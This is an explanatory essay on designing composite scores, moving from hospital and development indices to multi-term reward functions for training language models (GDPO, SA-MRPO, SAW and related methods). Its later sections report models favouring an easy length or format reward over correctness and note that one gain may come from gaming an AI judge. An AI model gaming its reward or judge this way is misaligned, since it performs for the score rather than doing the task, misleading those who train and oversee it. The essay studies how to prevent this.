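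Both rules make the composite more sensitive to one bad result. If a clerical error recorded B as 6.75 instead of 67.5 in the geometric row, the weighted sum of those levels would fall from 68.4 to 50.2, but the geometric mean would fall by half, from 66.7 to 33.4. If any component is recorded as zero, the geometric mean is also zero. Under min-max normalisation, the worst performer on each component scores zero, so the designer has to set the bottom of the scale below any score likely to occur.

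The minimum is especially vulnerable to noise. If all three components are really at 63 and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest recorded score averages about 59. Chance then determines which component scores lowest, and managers who respond to it will spend the next year working on a component that is no weaker than the others. Under this rule, people who work on B or C also get no credit for improving until A has caught up.

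The geometric mean helped A because A had the lowest score. If A had started at 90, the agent would have worked on B before A under the same formula, however much the designer cared about A. The United Nations ran into a version of this problem when it adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index.

### The Human Development Index after 2010

The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Before 2010 it was the plain average of the three. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, as Anand (2018) sets out in *Recasting Human Development Measures*.

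Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, explained the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). Under the old average, a gain in one dimension counted the same no matter how low the country scored in it, which critics had objected to for years. The new formula gives a gain more weight in dimensions where the country scores lower.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated the index's implied value for a year of life, meaning the extra income per person that would keep a country's score unchanged if its people lived one year less. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, this was 51 cents. In the richest countries it was about 9,000 dollars, more than 17,000 times as much, although average income was only 460 times higher. A poor country whose health service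 collapsed could therefore still improve its score with a little economic growth.

The formula shows why. The index uses the logarithm of income, and Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the current scales, which start at 100 dollars for income and 20 years for life expectancy. In a country with income y and life expectancy L, one year of life is worth

y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

dollars per person. If income is 110 dollars and life expectancy is 50, that comes to about 35 cents. Such a country's income score is barely above zero, so ten more dollars nearly double it. With the old average and the same scales, a year of life would be worth about 10 per cent of income in every country, or 11 dollars in this one. In a country with an income of 50,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80, the two methods give nearly the same answer, a little over 5,000 dollars.

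Rodríguez replied that these figures don't measure the value of a life, because the index measures people's capabilities and societies also value other things. He argued that the large differences between countries show only that income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion pointed out in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the reason for changing the index was also a claim about trade-offs. Anyone who objects to how the old index let one dimension replace another can't also hold that the exchange rates in the new index don't matter.

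For a score that people answer to, Ravallion has the better argument. A government that wanted to raise its index would respond to the exchange rate whatever the index was supposed to mean. Rodríguez's point about income also explains the high figures in rich countries better than it explains the 51 cents in Zimbabwe. Ravallion notes that the new formula changed the weight on income and also reduced the weight on longevity itself in poor countries. The case demonstrates an incentive, but neither Ravallion nor Rodríguez shows that any government changed its policy because of the new formula.

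Ravallion agreed that the old average was dubious and proposed replacing it with the Chakravarty index, a simple generalisation of the old formula that also makes the dimensions imperfect substitutes. A later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. A designer who wants both good incentives and a good ranking may have to test a formula separately for each.

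Multiplying the dimensions together does not prevent substitution within them. Our World in Data describes the education score as the plain average of two measures, the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that children can expect, so a gain in one still makes up fully for a shortfall in the other.

### Paying only for success on several tasks together

Some work has value only if several parts of it succeed. In a hypothetical medical trial, a nurse has ten hours a week to recruit patients and check records, and the trial is useless unless the nurse meets both a recruitment target and an accuracy target. Each hour of recruiting raises the chance of meeting the recruitment target by 8 percentage points, and each hour of checking raises the chance of meeting the accuracy target by 4.

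If each target earns a bonus of £100, an hour of recruiting is worth £8 and an hour of checking is worth £4, so the nurse only recruits. If the bonus instead depends on meeting both targets, and the two outcomes are independent, a nurse who recruits for h hours has a 0.08h × 0.04(10 − h) chance of earning it, which is highest at five hours each. If checking were a quarter as productive as recruiting, rather than half, the chance of a bonus would be lower, but five hours each would still be best.

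In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) study an agent for whom time on one activity replaces time on another, and a principal for whom the activities are complements. Success on one activity makes success on the other more valuable to the principal. The best pay scheme makes the same true for the agent by offering large rewards only for success on several activities. Ederer and colleagues add that in this model, the stronger the complementarity is for the principal, the more closely the best scheme ties the activities' rewards together.

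Such schemes are risky for the agent. The nurse who splits the time evenly has only an 8 per cent chance of meeting both targets. The joint bonus would have to be £1,000 to match the £80 the nurse could expect from separate bonuses, and the nurse would get nothing 92 per cent of the time. MacDonald and Marx also find that the best scheme is typically nonmonotone, so a better result can sometimes bring lower pay. Staff would find that hard to accept, and it could give them a reason to hide a success.

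Joint pay therefore suits tasks that a competent person usually completes. Engineers who train AI models do something similar when they count one reward term only if a harder one has reached a threshold.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

People can't pick the most rewarding component if they don't know which one it will be. Bevan and Hood made this argument about the English health service in 2004, and Ederer and colleagues quote their comparison with unseen exams, where the safest plan is to study the whole syllabus. By contrast, a ranking of law schools in the United States published its weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates. The publisher later signalled that it would be less open about its method.

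In Ederer and colleagues' model, the principal announces two pay formulas and chooses between them at random after the agent has done the work. One pays a rate β per point on the first task and a fraction k of that rate on the second, and the other reverses the rates. An agent who works on only one task earns a lot or a little depending on the draw, while one who works equally on both earns the same either way. A risk-averse agent therefore balances the work to insure against the draw.

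How far the agent goes depends on λ, the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, and on r, the agent's aversion to risk. When the agent works on both tasks, the gap between the effort on the easier task and the effort on the harder one is

ln((λ − k) / (1 − kλ)) / (rβ(1 − k)).

Suppose effort on the harder task is 20 per cent more burdensome (λ = 1.2), β is 1 and k is 0, so the agent is paid only for the task drawn. With r at 4, which Ederer and colleagues use in some of their calculations, the agent puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With r at 1, the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. If r is below about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task altogether, just as under published equal weights, so random weights do little to change the behaviour of people who don't mind risk.

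Ederer and colleagues find that random weights are more likely to beat the best published ones under these conditions:

- The agents' preference between the tasks is weak.
- The agents are strongly averse to risk.
- The principal badly needs both tasks.
- Errors in the two measures are small, or tend to go in the same direction.

Published weights are better if the principal knows which task each agent finds easier, since the principal can then pay more for the harder one. They are also better if the agent's preference for one task is stronger than the principal's need for balance, because insisting on balance then wastes effort.

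Random weights raise the wage bill because agents want compensation for the extra risk. Two agents who did the same work could also be paid differently purely by chance. In the example with r at 4, ignoring measurement error, the agent earns about a fifth less if the draw favours the harder task. A hospital that lost income this way would have a legitimate complaint.

The results are theoretical and depend on restricting the principal to simple formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrarily complicated published scheme could do better than a random one. But they think agents would struggle to understand such a scheme, and cite an experiment in which people facing complex incentives chose effort levels further from the most profitable one.

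When a job has many components, the designer can save money by measuring only a random selection each year. Measuring fewer components has much the same effect as lowering k. Agents spread their effort more evenly, but their pay depends more on luck.

### When uncertainty drives effort away

Efthymiou and colleagues show how uncertainty about a score can backfire. In their model, people have a rough idea of how much each feature contributes to their score and want to be fairly sure of passing. In the simplest case, where the uncertainties are independent and costs rise in a particular way, the effort that goes to a feature is proportional to

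m / (k₁ + k₂v).

Here m is the feature's expected contribution, v is the variance of the person's belief about that contribution, and k₁ and k₂ are positive numbers that are the same for every feature. If k₁ and k₂ are both 1, a feature with a variance of 1 gets half as much effort as one with the same expected contribution and no uncertainty. People will therefore put less effort into the important component if the designer leaves only that component vague.

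They also simulated people trying to lower their recorded risk of heart disease, using links between risk factors from a survey of medical experts. The simulated doctor scored only what a clinic can check: diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity. The designers of the score wanted people to change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking, which carried no weight. The simulated people still put a lot of effort into these habits, because a better diet improves all four clinical measures.

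In the simulation, as people became less certain of the weights, they shifted from changing their habits towards treating the clinical measures directly. Diet affects the score through four uncertain weights, so its contribution is very uncertain. With the simulation's figures, the variance of that contribution is nearly three times that of a clinical measure. People who knew too little about the weights could not be very sure of passing, however much effort they made. The simulation has no data on real patients' behaviour, so it illustrates the mechanism without testing it.

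These results are compatible with those of Ederer and colleagues. In their model, both tasks are equally uncertain and one always pays more when the other pays less, so agents can remove the risk by balancing their effort. This doesn't work when agents are unsure of each weight separately. A designer who wants to use uncertainty should publish the possible sets of weights and draw one at random, without leaving the important components riskier than the rest.

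Uncertainty can also favour some groups over others. Efthymiou and colleagues suggest studying what happens when some groups know less about a score than others. A large hospital trust may be able to hire someone who used to work for the regulator and can guess the weights, while a small one has to spread its effort without knowing which components count most.

### Weaker incentives, separate jobs and human judgement

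The designer can also attach less money to the whole score. This helps only if people have other reasons to do the neglected work, because halving the payment halves the return on every component and the same one still pays best. Staff who care about A may then turn to it, since the purpose of the work makes up a larger share of their motivation. Holmstrom and Milgrom find cases where a fixed wage is best even though good measures of output exist. But people may do less work overall, and those who never cared about A will still ignore it.

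A designer who can't get one agent to work on every component can make different people responsible for different ones. In the worked example, a team with 50 hours for A alone would raise it to 52.5, and a team with the other 50 hours would fill C and then raise B to 75. This protects A, but the manager now has to decide how many hours each team gets, which the weights were supposed to guide. The second team also still fills C before it works on B.

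Economists disagree about whether splitting tasks between people improves incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating easily measured tasks from the others. In *Optimal Task Assignments*, Balmaceda (2016) uses a model in which only incentives can favour one arrangement over another. He finds that the principal prefers to give both tasks to one person when time on one makes the other harder. In *Strategic Shirking*, DeVaro and Gürtler (2016) argue that workers may do badly on purpose at tasks they dislike, and unusually well at tasks they like, to influence which jobs they get later. A firm may therefore do better to promise that everyone will keep doing both tasks.

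Separation is also impractical when the same work serves several components, as it often does in a hospital ward or a classroom.

Someone can also use judgement to assess the components after the work is done. In an earlier version of their model, Ederer and colleagues let the principal choose between the two pay formulas after seeing the results. This balanced effort better than a random draw and exposed the agent to less risk. A principal who wants to save money tends to choose the formula that pays less for whatever the agent did most of, so agents expect to gain little by concentrating on one task.

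A human reviewer may have other motives, such as avoiding an argument with a powerful hospital, and people may spend their time persuading the reviewer instead of doing the work. A late decision can also penalise people who followed the published rules. When the Department for Education removed the ECDL from its 2018 tables, schools had already been teaching the course for months. Limits agreed in advance would reduce this problem. For example, a reviewer might be allowed to lower a composite score by at most ten points, and only after publishing the reasons.

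### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works well for one distortion may do nothing about another, so it helps to find the cause before changing the formula.

| Cause of the distortion | Remedy to try | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weights don't match what a point is worth, or one item earns too many points for nearly everyone | Change that weight or conversion rate | Costs differ between agents or change quickly |
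| One easy component keeps absorbing effort after further gains have stopped being useful | Cap it or give diminishing credit | Effort moves to the next easiest component |
| A good total hides an unacceptable result | Set a floor, or use a geometric mean | The weakest agents can't reach the floor, or the scale starts in the wrong place |
| The work is only as good as its weakest part | Use the minimum, or pay only for joint success | One noisy measure decides the result, or success is too rare |
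| Agents know which component is easiest for them and the designer doesn't | Draw the weights at random from published sets | Agents don't mind risk, or equal treatment matters more than balance |
| Rewards crowd out work that people would have done willingly | Attach less money to the score | People have no other reason to do the work |
| The components compete for one person's time and are easy to separate | Give them to different people | The tasks need coordination, or workers do badly on purpose to avoid some of them |
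| The easy points are false | Check the records independently and let a reviewer adjust the score | The reviewer is biased or sees only the same records |

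## Redesigning a reward used to train a model

When a model has favoured an easy reward term, its engineer can change the weights or the rule for combining the terms, as the designer of a hospital score can. The engineer can also change how the training program turns scores into updates.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared several of these options in *GDPO*. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems, write programs and use software tools, with two or three reward terms at a time. They compared GRPO with their own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), and also tried different weights and a conditioned reward, which gives credit for an easy term only if a harder one has reached a set threshold.

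### Normalising each term separately

GRPO normalises the total reward, while GDPO normalises each term on its own and then adds the results:

A(y) = w₁A₁(y) + w₂A₂(y) + … + wₙAₙ(y),

where Aᵢ(y) is (Rᵢ(y) − group average of Rᵢ) / group standard deviation of Rᵢ. MO-GRPO also divides each term by its standard deviation. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that extra terms don't make the updates larger. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

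Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs scored on two terms, each worth 0 or 1. If the first output scores 0 on both terms and the second scores 1 on only one of them, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second output scores 1 on both terms, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO gives the same advantages because the standard deviation has doubled too. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so success on both terms has a stronger effect than success on one.

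In larger groups, separate normalisation makes a rare success count for more. If a share p of the outputs passes a check, each passing output gets a normalised score of √((1 − p)/p) on that check. In a group of 16, that score is 1 if half the outputs pass and 3.9 if only one does. In the earlier group of four programs, GRPO gave the only working program an advantage of 0.58, the same as it gave two neatly laid-out programs that failed the tests. GDPO would give the working program 0.73 and the other two 0.42, before the final rescaling.

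The same arithmetic applies to rare failures. When 15 of 16 outputs satisfy an easy term, the one that fails scores −3.9 on that term, so a term that nearly every output satisfies can still have a large effect.

GDPO can't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give an example of three outputs that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say GDPO would not. But the two sets of normalised scores are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO gives zero as well. The training program could distinguish better outputs from worse ones here only if the weights were unequal.

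Normalisation also can't supply a correctness signal when every output in a group has the same correctness score. In the earlier code example, with a 1 per cent pass rate and 8 outputs per prompt, only about 8 per cent of groups contain both correct and incorrect outputs. Drawing 16 outputs would raise that share to 15 per cent, and 64 would raise it to 47 per cent. The engineer can also start with easier problems, or discard groups that don't contain both and sample more. That check must use the correctness term rather than the total reward, because incorrect outputs of different lengths can still have different total rewards.

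### Correct answers within 4,000 tokens

In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 outputs per problem. An output earned one point for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

Length was the easier term to satisfy, since a model can do so by stopping sooner. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its full score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. In the smallest model, correctness then recovered further under GDPO than under GRPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers grew longer.

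They then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a demanding American school competition:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over 4,000 tokens: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

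GDPO did better than GRPO in all three models, but neither method matched the untrained model's accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen. Separate normalisation therefore improved the balance somewhat but didn't stop the models from learning the easy term first.

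Liu and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between training runs. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

### Smaller weights and a conditioned reward

Liu and colleagues then tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. In a second set of runs, they paid for length only when the answer was correct. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of over-long answers:

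| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the plain reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long answers. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one term is much easier than the other. But GRPO's accuracy rose a little with each cut, so the weights may have somewhat affected correctness before they affected length.

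The weight probably had to fall so far because a long answer earns more than a short one only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of success by more than the length weight. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem with a short answer and a 30 per cent chance with a long one. At a weight of 1, the short answer earns 1.1 points on average and the long one 0.3. At a weight of 0.25, the short answer still earns more, 0.35 against 0.3. The long answer earns more only when the weight is below 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, the extra reasoning would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, which it is likely to do on few problems.

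With a conditioned reward, the short answer to the same problem earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points on average, so the long one earns more even at full weight. On an easy problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time with a short answer and 95 per cent with a long one, the short answer still earns more, 1.8 against 0.95. GDPO's normalisation would change the exact figures. The conditioned reward can therefore still favour long reasoning where it helps most. The benchmark results fit this pattern. Under GDPO with the conditioned reward at full weight, 12.3 per cent of answers were over-long on AIME, against 1.4 per cent on MATH, where the model was already right more than 93 per cent of the time.

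Under GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, but over-long answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and over-long answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. Averaged over all five benchmarks, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent and left GRPO's unchanged at 68.3.

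With a conditioned reward and a length weight of 0.5, GRPO matched GDPO's average accuracy of 70.4 per cent, but 17.1 per cent of its answers were over-long, compared with 4.9 per cent for GDPO at full weight. So GDPO's advantage with the conditioned reward was mostly in keeping answers short.

Liu and colleagues say that the weights worked more predictably once they had conditioned the length reward. That holds for GRPO, where the share of over-long answers on AIME rose with every cut in the length reward's weight. Under GDPO, the share jumped from 12.3 to 31.9 per cent at the first cut and then hardly changed, so an engineer would still have to find the right weight by trial and error.

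### When format lost to correctness

Training doesn't always favor the easier reward term. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools, which means sending structured requests to other software. A format term gave 1 point if the output had all the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A correctness term ranged from −3 to 3, with partial credit for the right tool, parameter names and values.

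One version of GRPO left out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. These are averages over five training runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to make better tool calls but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

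The wider range of the correctness term probably contributed too, though this inference is untested. Without the division, if only one of four equally correct outputs has the right format, that output gets an advantage of 0.75. If all four have the same format, but one call is fully correct and the others are completely wrong, the correct one gets 4.5, six times as much. Standard GRPO gives 1.73 in both cases. Leaving out the division therefore lets groups that differ in correctness dominate the update. An engineer could test this explanation by rescaling correctness to run from 0 to 1 and rerunning the training.

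He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found the same order of learning on this task even with standard GRPO. Correctness rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then. Correctness may well have had the higher return per update, although most designers would have expected format to be easier to learn. The model could earn part of a six-point range by naming the right tool, while format gave one point for getting everything right.

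### Whether GDPO's advantage holds up elsewhere

Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on two rewards, one of which measured the model's own certainty. Accuracy stayed at its peak through training when the researchers normalised each reward separately, but peaked early and drifted down when they added the rewards before normalising. They kept everything else the same, including the typical size of the advantages, so the order of adding and normalising probably caused the difference.

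*LightningRL* (2026) trained a model for both correctness and speed, normalising the two rewards separately, and found that fewer pairs of outputs had nearly the same advantage. This shows that the method preserves distinctions between outputs, but not that those distinctions produced a better model.

Three groups used both GRPO and GDPO as baselines for their own methods, so they had no obvious reason to favour either. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, GDPO scored higher than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8 per cent against 32.6) but lower with a 3-billion-parameter one (35.6 against 36.3). Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three models on science questions. GDPO led by 3.5 points with one model, and the two methods were within a point of each other with the other two. The largest difference they reported was in tool calling,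 where 93.8 per cent of outputs had the correct format under GDPO and 64.4 per cent under GRPO.

In the mathematics experiments in *ORPG*, averaged over three training runs, GDPO produced shorter answers than GRPO but was slightly less accurate, at 59.3 per cent against 60.7. Both scored well below the untrained model's 65.6 per cent.

Verma reports more clearly negative results. None of four GDPO variants, the first with five reward terms, beat a version that added the terms into one score and gave credit for minor ones only after success on correctness. One variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so those two are weak evidence against the method. Verma attributes the other two failures to dilution, in which each extra normalised term reduces correctness's share of the update.

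Other work also shows signs of dilution. In Liu and colleagues' programming experiment, the model earned rewards for passing tests and, once it passed them all, for a short answer. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Under GDPO, errors fell on all four benchmarks, but so did the share of tests passed, from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent on one of them. Under GRPO, that share rose on three of the four. Liang and colleagues also found that correctness fell under GDPO as they increased the number of rewards from one to three. With GRPO's summed reward, correctness held fairly steady, but the model learned the format and length terms less well.

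### Giving mastered terms less weight

GDPO keeps the weights fixed, so a term that the model has nearly mastered still gets its full share of the update whenever outputs differ on it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce that share automatically with a method they call SA-MRPO. They measure each term's saturation as

s = (batch average − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible)

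and multiply the term's weight by (1 − s)^γ. The exponent γ (gamma) controls how sharply the weight falls as the term fills up. If γ is 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

Suppose length is at 95 per cent of its maximum and correctness at 40 per cent. With equal starting weights, correctness gets 12 times the weight of length (0.6 / 0.05) when γ is 1, and about 1.9 times when γ is 0.25.

The new weights can reverse the direction of an update. For example, GDPO gives a positive advantage to an output with a normalised score of +2 for length and −1 for correctness, so training makes this short, wrong answer more likely. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ above which the advantage becomes negative and training makes the answer less likely. In this example, that value is about 0.28.

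SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, which covered five mathematics benchmarks in three settings. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5 to 16.5 per cent. But each method had only one training run per setting, so the 15 comparisons come from three pairs of runs, and a run that happened to go well could have scored higher on several benchmarks at once. SA-MRPO also produced more over-long answers in ten of the comparisons, though never more than 1.7 per cent.

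A further experiment used two or three runs per method. The length reward was full up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

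SA-MRPO's improvement over GDPO is much larger than the variation between runs, but its lead over SAW, a rival method from He and colleagues, is not. The lead over SAW was clearer in a separate test on problems like those in training, with correctness of 0.533 against 0.510. SA-MRPO's average also does not show that accuracy on AIME, the hardest problems, fell from 50.0 per cent before training to 28.3, while accuracy on the easier MATH500 rose from 60.0 to 77.0.

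Wang and colleagues didn't compare SA-MRPO with GDPO using a smaller fixed weight on length or a conditioned length reward, so it's unclear whether changing the weights during training works better than choosing a good weight at the start. In their programming runs, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but had more errors on two of those three. On the fourth, it did worse on both measures.

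The method also depends on an accurate measure of how much a term can still improve. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting some length rewards to zero regardless of the answer's length. With about 10 per cent of answers affected, correctness changed by less than half a point under every method. With about 30 per cent affected, it fell by 2.1 points under SA-MRPO with γ at 0.75, by 2.3 under SAW and by 5.9 under GDPO. Training normally raises correctness by 10 to 12 points. These results again come from single runs. When 30 per cent of the rewards are set to zero, s for length can't rise above about 0.7 even if every answer is short enough, so SA-MRPO keeps at least 40 per cent of the length weight when it should remove nearly all of it. They didn't test errors in the correctness reward.

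### Following the variation in each term

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) weights each reward term in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. If a share p of outputs scores 1 on a term and the rest score 0, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), so the weight shrinks as the model gets better at the term.

SAW gives far more weight than SA-MRPO to very rare successes. If 95 per cent of outputs satisfy the length limit and 40 per cent are correct, SAW gives correctness about 5 times the weight of length, and SA-MRPO with γ at 1 gives it 12 times. If only 1 per cent are correct, the ratios rise to about 43 for SAW and 20 for SA-MRPO.

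A coefficient of variation also depends on where the scale starts. A term that is 0 or 1 equally often has a coefficient of 1. If it were 1 or 2 instead, the coefficient would be a third, even though the outputs were the same. He et al. acknowledge this weakness and shift each scale so that its lowest possible value is close to zero, which requires knowing that value.

In their tool-calling runs, SAW made the model learn the format sooner once correctness had levelled off, but it raised final accuracy only slightly. With the smaller model, accuracy rose from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent under GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 under GDPO. With the larger one, it rose from 36.3 to 36.4 under GRPO and from 35.6 to 36.6 under GDPO. These figures are averages of four evaluations, but He and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. SAW also raised scores for text summaries, but the same AI judge provided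 both the reward and the final marks, so part of that gain could come from gaming the judge.

SAW takes very little extra computing. It lengthened each training step by less than 3 per cent, while a method that calculated a separate gradient for each reward lengthened it by 159 to 189 per cent. (A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers to raise a reward fastest.)

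### Separate policies and separate gradients

Liang and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus one that learns what bad answers look like under any of the rewards. The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. To write each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for every possible next token, with one weight per reward, and subtracts a share of the bad-answer policy's scores. An engineer can therefore change the weights after training. Liang and colleagues gave correctness, format and length the largest weight in turn, and each did best when its weight was largest.

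PRISM helped most with a small DeepSeek model on graduate-level science questions. With PRISM, the model gave a correct answer in the right format 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent with GDPO. Most of that gain came from formatting. The share of answers in the right format rose from 26.3 to 81.3 per cent, while accuracy rose from 28.4 to 33.0 per cent. A larger Qwen model gave a correct answer in the right format 28.6 per cent of the time with PRISM, compared with 27.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO.

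For a smaller Qwen model, Liang and colleagues report that PRISM leads GDPO by 8.0 points overall, but one of the averages used to calculate that lead doesn't match its components. Recalculating that average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. PRISM also has to run every policy for each token, so with three rewards it needs about four times the computation of a single policy.

Liang and colleagues also tried multiplying the rewards in GRPO, which resembles paying the nurse a bonus only for meeting both targets. In tool calling, the format was correct 88.2 per cent of the time with multiplied rewards, compared with 64.4 per cent with added rewards. But on the graduate-level questions, multiplying raised the smaller Qwen model's share of answers that were both correct and in the right format only from 10.5 to 11.2 per cent, while adding raised it to 21.2 per cent. Multiplying may give too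 little guidance to a model that rarely succeeds on both terms at once.

ORPG calculates a separate gradient for each reward and then combines them. If the gradients broadly agree, it partly evens out their sizes so that the larger one doesn't dominate. If they conflict and one reward has priority, it removes the part of the other gradient that points against the priority reward's gradient. Suppose correctness has priority and its gradient is (1, 0), while the length gradient is (−3, 2). Their sum is (−2, 2), which would make correctness worse. ORPG changes the length gradient to (0, 2), so the update becomes (1, 2) and improves correctness.

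In the mathematics runs, ORPG reached 66.7 per cent accuracy, up from 65.6 before training, while GRPO reached 60.7. ORPG's answers averaged 2,554 tokens, about a fifth fewer than before training but 986 more than GRPO's. ORPG also compared lengths only among correct answers, much as a conditioned reward does, while the baselines used the plain length reward. Removing the step that handles conflicts reduced ORPG's 6-point lead over GRPO by only 1.2 points, so limiting the length comparison to correct answers may well explain much of the rest.

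### Choosing a remedy

Before choosing among these methods, the engineer should check how often outputs to the same prompt get different scores on the hard term. If they almost never do, the model needs easier problems, more outputs per prompt or some training on worked solutions. A smaller weight on the easy term limits the harm in the meantime but doesn't teach the model to score better on the hard one.

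If the hard term does vary, the next question is whether the easy term has any value without it. A short wrong answer to a mathematics problem is useless, so it makes sense to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. But if a model earned its safety reward only for helpful answers, a harmless refusal and a dangerous, unhelpful answer would both score zero, and training would not favor the refusal. Terms like helpfulness and safety should stay separate, with weights that reflect how much each matters.

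Separate normalisation is most useful when the terms have very different ranges, as in tool calling. If there are many minor terms, the engineer has to raise the weight on correctness so that they don't dilute it. Reweighting by saturation suits a term on which the model's score gets high early in training but still varies, provided the term's real maximum is known.

All four remedies give the hard reward more influence over training, so its mistakes matter more. Suppose a model solves 1 per cent of problems, and the program that checks its answers wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts are then wrong. The remedies would treat these answers as follows:

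| Remedy | Effect on a wrong answer that the checker accepts | What it assumes about the hard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller weight on the easy term | Its false point makes up more of the total | It is accurate enough to lead training |
| Separate normalisation | If it is the only one accepted out of 16, it scores 3.9 on correctness | Rare successes are mostly genuine |
| Conditioned reward | It can earn the easy reward as well | A pass nearly always means real success |
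| Reweighting by saturation | Correctness looks almost unlearned, so it keeps nearly all its weight | A low average means room to improve |

With conditioning, a short, correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects loses two points instead of one, and the model may learn to avoid a good method. The strongest results for conditioning come from mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. When another model assigns the hard reward, an engineer should mark a sample of accepted and rejected answers by hand before making other rewards depend on that reward.
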